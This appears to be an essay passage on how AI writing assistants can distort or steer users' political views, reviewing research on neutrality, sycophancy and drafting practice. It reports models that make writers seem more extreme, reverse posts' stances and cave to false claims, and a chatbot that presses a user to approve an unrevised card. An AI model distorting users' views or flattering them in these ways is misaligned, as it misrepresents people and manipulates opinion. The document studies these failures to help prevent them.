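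Some evidence supports the first explanation. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work. People realised they understood it less well than they had thought, and their positions became less extreme. Listing reasons did not have the same effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who answered the fixed questions alone ended up slightly more extreme than those who watched the video. A person who thinks alone may therefore just rehearse their own side, and a good question could interrupt that.

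The Stanford results are ambiguous. Participants considered more perspectives, but their arguments did not improve. The moderation occurred mainly among people who started with little confidence in their position and were easily swayed by cues from political elites. These people may have had the most to gain from reflection, but they may also have been the most likely to pick up on what the chatbot seemed to encourage.

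A change of opinion is not evidence of good reasoning. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) compared three ways of organising discussions in Geneva about political rights for foreigners. Opinions changed most when participants did not have to take a position at the start. But those participants showed no measurable gain in knowledge, discussed the issue poorly, and were the most influenced by their group.

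Looking at whether people change places can help. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measure *opinion mixing*, or how far deliberation reshuffles who agrees with whom. They use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of people before and after:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Here are invented stances on the apartment block for four residents, with two possible results of talking to a chatbot.

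| Resident | Before | Everyone moves inward | Two people move a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| τ, compared with before | | 1 | 0.33 |

The last two columns contain the same four scores, so they have the same average and spread. When everyone moves inward, all six pairs keep their order and τ is 1, as we'd expect if a chatbot softened every view. In the last column, A and B swap places, as do C and D, so τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. This could mean that A and D found reasons to reconsider and the others didn't. But random answers also lower τ, and everyone might move inward for the same good reason, so τ is only a clue to whether the chatbot softened their views.

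A better test would vary the quality of the opposing arguments. Independent judges could pick some issues with a strong argument against the participant's position and others with only weak ones. Participants who are reasoning well should moderate their views more on the first set. If the chatbot is flattening their views, they would moderate about equally on both. The test should also include people who start near the middle on a question where the evidence clearly favours one side. If none of them become firmer after talking to the chatbot, it is probably flattening their views.

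Researchers should also read what people write, because two very different statements might both score 0.45. A resident who goes from "stop the block" to "I'd accept it if they moved the site gate" has become more moderate by adding a condition, while one who ends up with "I have some concerns about the block" has only become vaguer.

### Can an assistant be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral. The middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can be sure of a system's effects or its developers' intentions. The people who produce and select training data bring their own biases to it.

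They don't think developers should give up on neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single response, an assistant can refuse, avoid the direct question, present every reasonable viewpoint, or label its own bias. Refusing is clear but can leave people without information they need. Presenting every viewpoint is fairer, but it makes the answer long and may make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

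Other approximations apply to a whole system. One gives all users similar answers whatever the system knows about them, and another matches each user's leaning. Matching could easily amplify people's views. Similar answers don't suit drafts, which should differ when users' views differ, but the principle works for the rest of the help. Users on opposite sides should get equally open questions, the same standard of fact-checking, and opposing arguments of similar strength.

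*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality in a way that developers can measure. People on each side of an issue read an answer and say whether it fairly includes their perspective. The neutral answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which Stray calls *maximum equal approval*.

He rejects a simpler standard, that an assistant should never change anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions would try to stop people from changing their minds, perhaps by hiding a good argument. It could therefore be steering people toward the views they already have.

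The details of the definition matter. Suppose both sides rate three answers about the apartment block.

| Answer | Opponents who approve | Supporters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the traffic | 80% | 25% |
| Says that the issue is complicated | 45% | 45% |
| Explains both cases in detail | 60% | 65% |

A rule that required exactly equal approval from both sides would choose the second answer, even though more people on each side approve of the third. A rule that compared answers by their approval on whichever side likes them less, and chose the highest, would avoid this and seems closer to what Stray intends.

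Someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray admits this is difficult, and that an adversary could make a fringe position look more popular than it is. Approval could also be very low on the most heated topics. Fisher and colleagues are therefore right that political judgements remain, but perfect neutrality is not a realistic requirement, and Stray gives developers a way to compare answers.

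His definition suits what an assistant says in its own voice. A resident's letter against the block shouldn't need approval from the block's supporters, but an AI developer could show them the facts and counterarguments that the assistant gave the resident and ask whether these were fair.

### When the view rests on a false claim

Suppose the user wants the letter to say "the council never consulted anyone", but the council's website lists a consultation in March. The assistant has several options.

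| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Write the letter without comment | It keeps the user's words and avoids an argument. | The council can dismiss the letter by pointing to the consultation. |
| Ask how the user knows | The user may find the mistake, or may know something the assistant doesn't. | The user may simply repeat the claim, and the assistant is holding back what it found. |
| Drop the claim silently | The letter is accurate. | The user loses their main point without knowing why. |
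| State the fact and give the source | The user can check it and decide what it changes. | The assistant may be wrong, and the user may defer to it. |

The last option is usually best if the claim matters to the user's view. The assistant should make the correction briefly, outside the draft, and then ask, "Does that change what you want to say?" It shouldn't suggest a replacement complaint. The user can then decide whether to drop the point or keep it, perhaps because they think a notice on a website doesn't count as asking anybody.

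The user may also insist that they are right. When Ji, Wang and Wang (2023) tested this with GPT-4 in *Building an AI Reflection Agent for Policy Deliberation*, the model first corrected a false claim and then gave in. An assistant shouldn't agree with a claim it has good evidence against, but it can still help the user find wording such as "I never heard about a consultation", which may be true and keeps the user's experience in the letter. If the assistant can't check a claim, it should say so and suggest where the user could look.

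An assistant needs to apply the same standard to both sides. If it corrects opponents' traffic figures but doesn't check supporters' housing figures, it can steer people even if everything it says is accurate. It should also correct only factual claims, such as "there was no consultation", and not opinions, such as "the building is too tall".

If the assistant stays silent, the user can't fix an error they don't know about, and the letter would falsely accuse the council.

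### When the user has not met the main opposing argument

Suppose the user opposes the block and hasn't mentioned the main argument for it, which is that the school may close without new families. If the assistant doesn't raise this argument, it avoids pulling the user toward a more moderate view. But the user may have no answer when the council raises it, or may hear it after signing the letter and wish they had known earlier.

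The assistant could ask what supporters of the block would say, as a facilitator would. The user then does the thinking, but may come up with only a weak version of the other side's case. Supplying the argument avoids that problem but probably influences the user more. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 527 US participants. Some defended their own position against a chatbot, while others argued against their own position and the chatbot defended it. People moved about 0.2 standard deviations further toward the opposing view when the chatbot supplied the arguments for it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the chatbot in the other group was defending what participants already believed.

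The assistant can reasonably wait until the user has put their own view into words, then ask what the other side would say. If the user misses the main argument, the assistant can give it in a sentence or two, say who makes it, and ask whether they want to respond. It could choose the argument with a version of Stray's test, picking the one that most supporters would recognise as their own. After giving one argument, it should stop unless the user wants more, since a series of objections can make people defensive. It should include the argument in the letter only if the user wants it there.

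How much harm the assistant does by staying silent depends on what the user is going to do. The harm is much greater before a vote or a public hearing than when the user is only writing to a friend.

### When the user asks what the assistant thinks

Developers' rules against unsolicited opinions don't settle what to do when a user asks for one. "What do you think?" can mean "is my argument any good?", "have I missed anything?" or "should the council approve the block?" If the meaning is unclear, the assistant should ask. It can answer the first two questions fairly directly, but the answer to the third depends on values that the user's neighbours disagree about.

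The main reason to give an opinion is that the user has asked for it, which makes any persuasion open. A refusal may seem evasive, especially if the assistant's choice of facts has already suggested a leaning. But the Yale moderators shifted votes by about 20 points with three short statements, and an assistant may have the same conversation with thousands of residents. Users who are still forming their own view also find an opinion harder to set aside.

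A third option is to explain the best case on each side and what the choice between them depends on. This is the best default while the user is working out their view. The assistant should say why it isn't taking a side ("I'd rather not sway you while you're still deciding") and shouldn't claim to have no leanings, since it may have some that nobody has detected. If the user has settled on a view and still wants the assistant's opinion, and the developer allows it, the assistant can give a short answer with its main reason and the best reason against it. The assistant should keep all of this out of the user's draft unless they ask for it.

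If the assistant withholds its opinion on a question of values, the user loses fairly little, because they can easily find other opinions. They lose more when the question has a well-supported answer. If the user asks whether the block will shade the playground in winter and the plans show that it will, the assistant should say so.

### When the user only wants the text written

Some users will say, "Just write the letter, I don't need a debate." The assistant could write it immediately, ask a question first, add arguments to strengthen it, or challenge the user's position. Writing it immediately respects the request and is usually right if the user's view is clear. Challenging the position would ignore what the user has just said. Extra arguments might make the letter more convincing, but they would be the assistant's arguments under the user's name, so the assistant should offer them separately,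 if at all.

If the request is vague and the assistant writes immediately, it chooses the complaint for the user. One short question, such as "What would you most like the council to do?", takes a few seconds to answer. If the user doesn't want to answer it, the assistant can stay as close as possible to what they said and mention anything it had to assume.

The assistant should still point out a false claim in a short note outside the draft, because the user presumably doesn't want to send a letter that the council can easily refute. It can normally leave out the opposing argument. The user then doesn't test their view, but they are entitled to make that choice.

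## Drafting the statement and checking it with the user

After asking its questions and raising any facts the user needs, the assistant drafts a statement from the user's few remarks. Drafting involves choosing the framing, the labels and how strongly to state the view, so a draft can steer the user even if the assistant has listened carefully. The following procedure is meant to leave those choices with the user.

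1. Collect the user's own phrases, word for word, before writing anything.
2. List the points and mark the *provenance* of each, meaning whether it came from the user or the assistant.
3. Offer two or more short wordings that differ in framing, and let the user reject them all.
4. Draft at the strength the user used, keeping hedges and any tension the user hasn't resolved.
5. Tell the user what the draft contains that they didn't say.
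6. Check the draft with questions that invite correction.

### Collecting phrases and recording their source

Suppose the assistant asks the apartment-block user when the block first felt wrong. They reply, "I only found out from the sign on the fence. By then it was already decided. And there are lorries at the gate at drop-off." The assistant then asks whether it would still feel wrong if the council had held a proper hearing and approved the same building. "Less, probably," the user says. "It's a bit tall. But they should have asked first." The assistant now has nine phrases from these replies and the first message.

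| Phrases | How they came up |
|---|---|
| "feels wrong"; "I'm not against housing"; "It's like nobody asked us" | The user's first message |
| "I only found out from the sign on the fence"; "By then it was already decided"; "there are lorries at the gate at drop-off" | Answer to an open question |
| "Less, probably" | Answer to a case the assistant made up |
| "It's a bit tall"; "they should have asked first" | Volunteered in the same answer |

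All nine are the user's words, but "Less, probably" needs more care than the others because the assistant brought up the hearing. A label of only "human" or "AI" wouldn't show that. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that such labels also can't show how proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped the same passage, and proposes linking each request to the text it changed.

The assistant should keep this record as it goes, because the user probably won't remember. In a study by Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 people thought of ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to recall whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the chatbot. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both.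 (Someone who is normally right 95% of the time would then be right about 49% of the time.) When the person had supplied the idea and the chatbot had helped write the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

Some evidence supports getting the user's words down first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half had to come up with three ideas of their own first. The second group felt more ownership of the result (an average rating of 4.99 against 3.97) and had more original ideas, but took about two minutes longer. The extra ideas are partly a result of the design, since this group had to produce three alone. The researchers also supplied the claims, so participants never had to work out what they thought.

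*PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing replies to people seeking mental health support, found a similar preference. One participant felt they were mostly editing the AI's work and suggested that they could write something first and the tool could clean it up.

### Offering more than one wording

From the nine phrases, the assistant could offer two openings:

- "What bothers me is how this was decided. It's like nobody asked us."
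- "What bothers me is the site itself. There are lorries at the gate at drop-off, and the block is a bit tall."

It then asks which is closer, or whether the user means something else. Suppose the user replies, "The first one, mostly. But the lorries are a pain." The user has chosen the framing and said that the second concern belongs in the letter.

The main argument for offering two drafts is that, with only one, the framing depends on what the model happens to produce. Research on suggestion format supports offering two only indirectly. Writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) felt that the text remained theirs when suggestions were optional, but that an AI encroached on it by inserting or overwriting text directly. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites earlier work in which suggesting whole paragraphs may have improved the writing but reduced ownership. Both results favour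 short, optional wordings, but neither study compares one suggestion with several. Two wordings from the same model may also share a slant, so "something else" has to be a real option for the user.

### Keeping the user's strength

Models tend to make people sound more confident than they are. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 UK adults give their opinion on political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made participants seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than the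 paragraphs they wrote themselves.

Apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had sounded among the least confident, but by only 2.6 for those who already sounded sure. Some of this difference may be chance, since a paragraph that happens to get a low rating will usually seem less confident than any other version. But the difference is still a bad sign for people with half-formed views, who hedge because they are unsure.

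The models distorted less when they had more of the writer's own prose. Across 20 scales, the average change was about 10 points when a model had only the rating or the bullet points, and 5 to 6 when it had the full paragraph. In a follow-up study, a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the shift toward extremity, so a developer can't rely on a line in the prompt. Checking the draft against each of the user's phrases might work better, although Röttger and colleagues didn't test it.

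In the apartment block example, the draft keeps the user's phrase "a bit tall" and the "It's like" in "It's like nobody asked us". The user thinks a hearing would have helped, but they would still find the building tall. A draft that tidied this up by leaving out one of these views would resolve the tension for them.

### A poor draft

Suppose a different assistant had gone further during the conversation. It asked whether the lorries put children in danger ("I suppose so") and offered the word "overdevelopment" ("yes, that"). Then it wrote this:

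> The new apartment block by the school feels wrong. Nobody asked us. I only found out from the sign on the fence, and by then it was already decided, as happens with every development in this town. There are lorries at the gate at drop-off, which puts our children in danger. The building is too tall, and the council should have consulted residents first. This is overdevelopment.

The user says it's great. The draft has ten clauses.

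| Source | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | feels wrong; nobody asked us; found out from the sign; already decided; lorries at drop-off | 5 |
| Paraphrase | too tall; should have consulted residents first | 2 |
| Additions the user accepted | children in danger; overdevelopment | 2 |
| Addition nobody noticed | as happens with every development in this town | 1 |

The assistant added only three of the draft's ten clauses, but those three supply most of the argument, so the draft is less faithful to the user's view than the count suggests. They turn a complaint about one decision into a case against development in general. One of the three, which nobody noticed, also makes a factual claim that the user never made.

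The count also overstates how faithful the draft is. "Nobody asked us" counts as the user's words even though the hedge is gone, and "too tall" counts as a paraphrase of "a bit tall". The draft also leaves out "I'm not against housing" and "Less, probably", the two phrases that would have shown the council this person is open to persuasion. A provenance count should therefore check what happened to each of the user's phrases as well as where each of the draft's phrases came from. Of the user's nine phrases, this draft keeps five, strengthens two and drops two.

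### Why "Does this capture it?" is a weak check

The easiest answer to "Does this capture it?" is yes, because the draft is on the right topic, contains phrases the user remembers and is probably better written than anything they had in mind. The choice blindness experiments showed that people can also accept the reverse of an answer they gave minutes earlier.

The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had good reason to catch mistakes, since they had just written their own paragraph and were told to edit the AI's version until it was right. They edited it only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own, and most of those who did said it better reflected their opinion. Yet most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Warning a new group about this, before they edited and again before they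 chose, didn't change how often they edited or how often they preferred the AI version. People might check more carefully when a letter will go out under their name, but the results suggest that a user's approval alone is poor evidence that a draft reflects their view.

People similarly fail to notice when a draft's style isn't their own. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. By an automated measure, the edited versions were still closer in style to AI text than to the participants' own writing, but participants thought both represented them equally well. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. Concrete errors may be easier to catch than a change of tone, which is a reason to direct the user's attention to tone.

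Better questions make it easy to object:

- "Which sentence would you not say aloud?"
- "Is anything here stronger than you meant?"
- "What did you tell me that isn't in it?"

These questions assume that something is wrong, so an obliging user may invent a fault. That seems a smaller risk, because the user then replaces the assistant's words with their own. The assistant could also ask the user for their main point in a sentence before showing the draft, then compare the two. In Wu's experiment, some people who hadn't reported a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a mismatch between reasons and text can reveal an error. Asking after the user has accepted the draft could entrench a mistake, as in the Swedish experiments.

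### The finished statement

Here is a better first draft for the apartment-block user:

> Something about the new apartment block by the school feels wrong. I'm not against housing, but it's like nobody asked us. I only found out from the sign on the fence, and by then it was already decided. The block is a bit tall, and there are lorries at the gate at drop-off. I'd probably mind less if you had asked first.

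Below it, the assistant adds a note: "I combined two of your answers to write the last sentence. You haven't said what you'd like the council to do." *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that attaching AI comments to the relevant passage improved writers' sense of agency and ownership, so it may help to put the note beside the last sentence.

The assistant then asks which sentence the user would not say aloud. "'I'm not against housing, but'," they reply. "That's what people say when they are." The assistant's only contribution to that sentence was the word "but", and it had turned a sincere remark into a stock disclaimer. The user adds, "Just ask us before the next one. And no lorries till the kids are in." The finished statement reads:

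> Something about the new apartment block by the school feels wrong. I'm not against housing. It's like nobody asked us. I only found out from the sign on the fence, and by then it was decided. The block is a bit tall, and there are lorries at the gate at drop-off. I'd probably mind less if you had asked first. Please ask us before the next one, and keep lorries away from the gate till the kids are in.

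The statement makes two requests the council can act on, and both came from the user, though the wording isn't elegant. If the council did hold a consultation, the phrase "if you had asked first" will have to change, but the sentence about the sign can stay.

The plainer letter may also be less effective. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and that AI-assisted paragraphs persuaded them more. This persuasive advantage came from the paragraphs that distorted the writer most, and those that distorted little had no significant advantage. So a user who wants to win may reasonably prefer a stronger letter. The assistant can offer one as a separate version and say what it has strengthened.

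### What a feeling of ownership can show

Many studies of AI writing tools measure *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a text is one's own, but this may not be a good substitute for asking whether a draft is accurate.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short answers to exam-style questions with several versions of a chatbot, one of which replied only with questions. The table gives the average ownership rating, from 1 to 5, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of their text people could recall later.

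| | Ownership | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot that only asks questions | 4.25 | 0.78 |
| Writing alone | 4.71 | 0.88 |

There is a good case for asking questions before supplying text, but the questions nearly doubled the time people needed, to about six minutes, which was longer on average than people took writing alone. One participant who already knew what they wanted to argue found the questions frustrating and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts". In another version, people had to write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. This raised their sense of ownership by only about one point and didn't improve recall, although several participants liked being asked for their own idea first.

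Ownership ratings also rose by one point when users had to hold down four keys at once to unblur the chatbot's replies. Holding down keys can't make a text more accurate, so the ratings must partly reflect effort, or the fact that people write more themselves when they can't copy a reply.

*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution, because it suggests that people can feel more ownership of a text that contains less of their own writing. Its 176 participants could request AI suggestions one sentence at a time, and about 30% of the final text came from those suggestions. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1.03 points lower on a 7-point scale than for an email they wrote alone, though differences between the tasks may explain some of that gap. When the suggestions imitated the participant's style, ownership rose by 0.43 points, even though the AI's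 share of the text also rose by about five percentage points.

One problem with drafting in the user's own phrases is that the assistant's additions also sound like the user. The more closely the draft imitates the user, the more the user depends on the assistant to point out what it added.

### A chatbot that writes down people's values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the system closest to this procedure in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It is a chatbot built on GPT-4 that interviews people and writes a card stating a value they hold. They built it to collect a set of human values for training AI models.

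The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, and said what a good answer should take into account. The chatbot then asked about choices the participant had made, people they admired, and what they paid attention to when deciding. The approach follows Charles Taylor's idea that values are standards people use in choosing and care about for more than practical reasons. The chatbot put the participant's values on cards, each with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to pay attention to, and the participant could ask for changes. Participants also judged which of other people's values were wiser.

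Ninety-seven percent of participants produced a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. The system also scored better than a rival process in which people voted on short statements, so the ratings probably reflect more than politeness.

They are still ratings of recognition, given soon after the interview by people who had no deliberately wrong card for comparison. If a new card closely resembled an existing one, the system showed the participant the existing card, which came from somebody else's interview. Ninety-five percent of people said such a card represented them well, which suggests that recognition can be loose. Perhaps they really shared the value, since a model had screened the matches. But the 500 participants ended up with only 85 distinct cards, and a card that suits many people can't include much that is particular to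 one of them.

*AI and My Values* (2026) uses a harder test. Participants rated replies from three chatbot personas without knowing which was which: one based on their own conversations, one opposite to it, and one random. An assistant could similarly show its draft next to an equally polished one with a different framing.

A transcript published by Klingefjord and colleagues shows what can happen when a chatbot tries to get a user to approve its draft. A participant began by saying that abortion would be murder. The chatbot later produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, but only if the user was a Christian, saying other religions were false. The chatbot explained that the card was personal and asked whether they were satisfied with it as it was. When they said no, it explained again and asked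 whether the card was accurate. The participant replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, and the transcript shows no revised card.

The participant had stated the same condition three times, and a few more words on the card would have covered it. Their opening claim about abortion was also missing from the card. Klingefjord and colleagues see that as a success, because they want the values behind people's slogans. This makes sense for training a model that has to serve everyone, but a person who wanted help stating their view on abortion would have ended up with a statement that left it out. When a user says that a draft is wrong, the assistant should change the draft before asking again.

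### When the user wants a quick draft

Many people just want a draft, and they may switch to a different assistant if this one insists on six steps. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit an AI draft than write alone, even for texts where their personal style mattered. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which people accepted lower pay in exchange for AI help with writing.

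A shorter version keeps the steps that cost the user least:

1. Ask one question if the message is vague.
2. Build the draft from the user's own sentences, with the hedges left in.
3. Below the draft, say in a line or two what you added and what else the user might have meant.
4. Ask which sentence they would cut.

If the apartment-block user had sent only the first message and refused to answer questions, the draft might read:

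> Something about the new apartment block by the school feels wrong. I'm not against housing. It's like nobody asked us. Could you tell me how this was decided?

The note would say, "I added the question at the end. If the building or the traffic bothers you more, I can change it. Is there a sentence you'd cut?" The user can read all of this in well under a minute.

Many users will ignore the note, judging by how rarely people edited their drafts. In the short version, the assistant therefore has to protect them mainly by leaving things out of the draft. A user who is in a hurry but willing to talk could also dictate a rough paragraph instead of typing a few words. This might take a minute, and the models that Röttger and colleagues tested distorted people's views about half as much when given a full paragraph.

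## Testing a model's output for slant

Users often approve drafts that don't match their views, so a developer can't rely on them to report a slant. The developer can instead compare a model's input with its output. This method works on thousands of texts without involving any users, but it can't show whether anybody's beliefs changed.

### Scoring posts before and after editing

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve the opinion in a text when instructed to. They used human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Other researchers had already labelled each text as for or against its topic. Some were Twitter posts on topics such as feminism and atheism, and the rest were single-sentence arguments on topics such as gun control and the death penalty.

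Nine models improved the posts and turned the arguments into posts. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Their instructions were to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For each text, each model answered three differently worded requests five times each, producing 15 new versions.

The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using embeddings, which place similar texts close together. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts on each side, then measured which average a new text was closer to. They combined the results from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score was on the correct side for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments.

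If x is the score of the original and y is the score of the model's version, the bias is y − x. A post that goes from 0.3 to 0.4 has a bias of +0.1. The 15 versions of one post tend to resemble each other, so treating them as 15 independent results would make the estimate look too certain. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore used a *mixed-effects model*:

y − x = average bias + effect of the original side + offset for this text + offset for this request + remaining error

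The two offsets allow for texts or requests that produce unusually large shifts. The researchers fitted this model separately for each topic and each language model, using equal numbers of posts for and against.

### What the models changed

Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted the Twitter posts significantly on all six topics, and toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns on both kinds of text, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias.

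Tsirtsis and colleagues also prompted the models for an opinion on each topic. The correlation between these stated opinions and the bias in the models' edits was 0.41, which accounts for only about 17% of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17), so a developer can't infer how a model edits from its stated opinions. Atheism is the clearest exception to the correlation. The models' stated opinions of it were positive, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

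The main analysis leaves out every version that crossed the midpoint, because a user would be unlikely to post something that contradicts their own view. This may overestimate users, since many people in the choice blindness experiments accepted reversed answers. The crossings were also common, as the table shows for two of the models. The death penalty figures come from the arguments, and the others from the Twitter posts.

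| Topic | Gemma: against → for | Gemma: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but its reversals were still lopsided on three of the four topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they added the reversed versions back in.

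Some reversals look like misreadings. One writer mocked a warning about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model rewrote the post as a sincere warning about Arctic ice, which raised the score from 0.21 to 0.97. Another model turned a rude question about electing a woman over 60 into praise for her experience. Models may be making posts kinder and more uplifting, whatever the topic. This could also help explain the atheism result, since one model turned a post denying that Jesus was real into a tribute to his inspiring story. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

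However, the score measures how closely a text resembles known texts on one side, not how strongly the writer feels. For example, one person asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing them but said they were still voting for her. The edited version made the same two points more cheerfully, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. If editing only makes each writer's side easier to recognise, favourable posts will score higher and opposing posts lower, as if editing had strengthened their views. These changes would roughly cancel in the average, so the finding of directional bias is more secure than any claim about strength of feeling would be.

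### Three cases with the same two posts

The average can also hide real changes. In the mathematical part of their study, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an AI system's effect on a post with the formula

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the *neutral point*, the score that the system leaves unchanged, and m is the share of a post's distance from v that remains after editing. If m is 0.75, the system moves every post a quarter of the way toward v.

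Suppose a tester gives an assistant two posts about the apartment block, one scoring 0.8 and the other 0.2. In the first case, the outputs score 0.80 and 0.35. Dividing the gap between the outputs by the gap between the originals gives m = (0.80 − 0.35) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75. Substituting the first post's scores into the formula gives 0.80 = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25v, so v = 0.8. The other cases work the same way.

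| | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | m | v | Mean shift | Gap (originally 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.8 | +0.075 | 0.45 |
| Flattening | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Amplification | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The mean shift alone would reveal the first assistant's slant but not the effects of the other two. The second assistant halves the gap between the writers, and the third widens it by one-third. A tester needs to report the gap, or the shift on each side, as well as the mean. The mixed-effects model already includes this information in the effect of the original side, but the headline results use only the average.

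The third case falls outside the study's assumptions, which require m to be between 0 and 1. With m at 1.33, the formula would turn a post's score of 1 into 1.17, which is impossible, so a system that amplifies views must have a weaker effect near the ends of the scale. The formula also can't describe a system that adds 0.1 to every post's score, because setting m to 1 leaves every post unchanged. The first case therefore includes some flattening as well as directional bias.

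The mean shift also depends on whose posts the tester chooses. It equals (1 − m) × (v − the average original score). If most residents oppose the block and their posts average 0.3, the flattening assistant produces a mean shift of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.1, and a tester could mistake the assistant for one that favours the block. Using equal numbers of posts from each side avoids this mistake, but then the flattening doesn't show up in the mean at all.

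Random scoring errors can also look like flattening. A post that scores 0.95 partly by luck will probably score lower after any edit, even a small one that preserves its meaning. Testers could estimate this effect by having people make such edits and scoring the edited posts.

### From single posts to a social network

Tsirtsis and colleagues used the formula to model how opinions change when many people read each other's edited posts. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the edited opinions of the people they follow. The weight on the starting opinion, λ, represents stubbornness.

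If everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is balanced so that nobody has more of it overall, the long-run shift in average opinion is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the mean shift from a single edit

For the first assistant in the table, with λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 1.47. The shift of 0.075 grows to about 0.11 because people respond to edited posts and the assistant then edits their responses. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, where 60% of users had their posts edited, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the single-edit shift. These figures illustrate a risk rather than measure it, because they depend on assumptions about how people influence each other.

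The researchers also audited "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the Grok model adds context to other people's posts. They collected 1,170 claims from Grok about 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's claims were supportive 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts, an estimated difference of 24 percentage points. X publishes its instructions to Grok, so the researchers could remove them one at a time. The difference stopped being significant only when they removed a line about "challenging mainstream narratives". The posts dated from 2016 and covered one topic, but the audit shows that a single sentence in a prompt can produce a slant. Developers should test the finished product, including its instructions, as well as the underlying model.

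### What models write when nobody gives them a side

Editing tests need an original opinion to compare with. Someone with a half-formed view may not supply one, so it also helps to know what a model writes when the request takes no side. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) is a test for this, built from real conversations with chatbots. It combines 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 political issues, for about 2.5 million prompts.

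They ran a smaller set of these prompts on eight models in November 2024. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, also sorted all the answers, including its own, into five categories from "only pro" to "only con", plus refusals. GPT-4o mini gave the same category of answer at least half the time on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues. On 111 of those, that answer was positive or negative rather than balanced. Almost everyone wants a consistent answer on some of these issues, such as domestic violence, but others are contested, such as gender-inclusive language.

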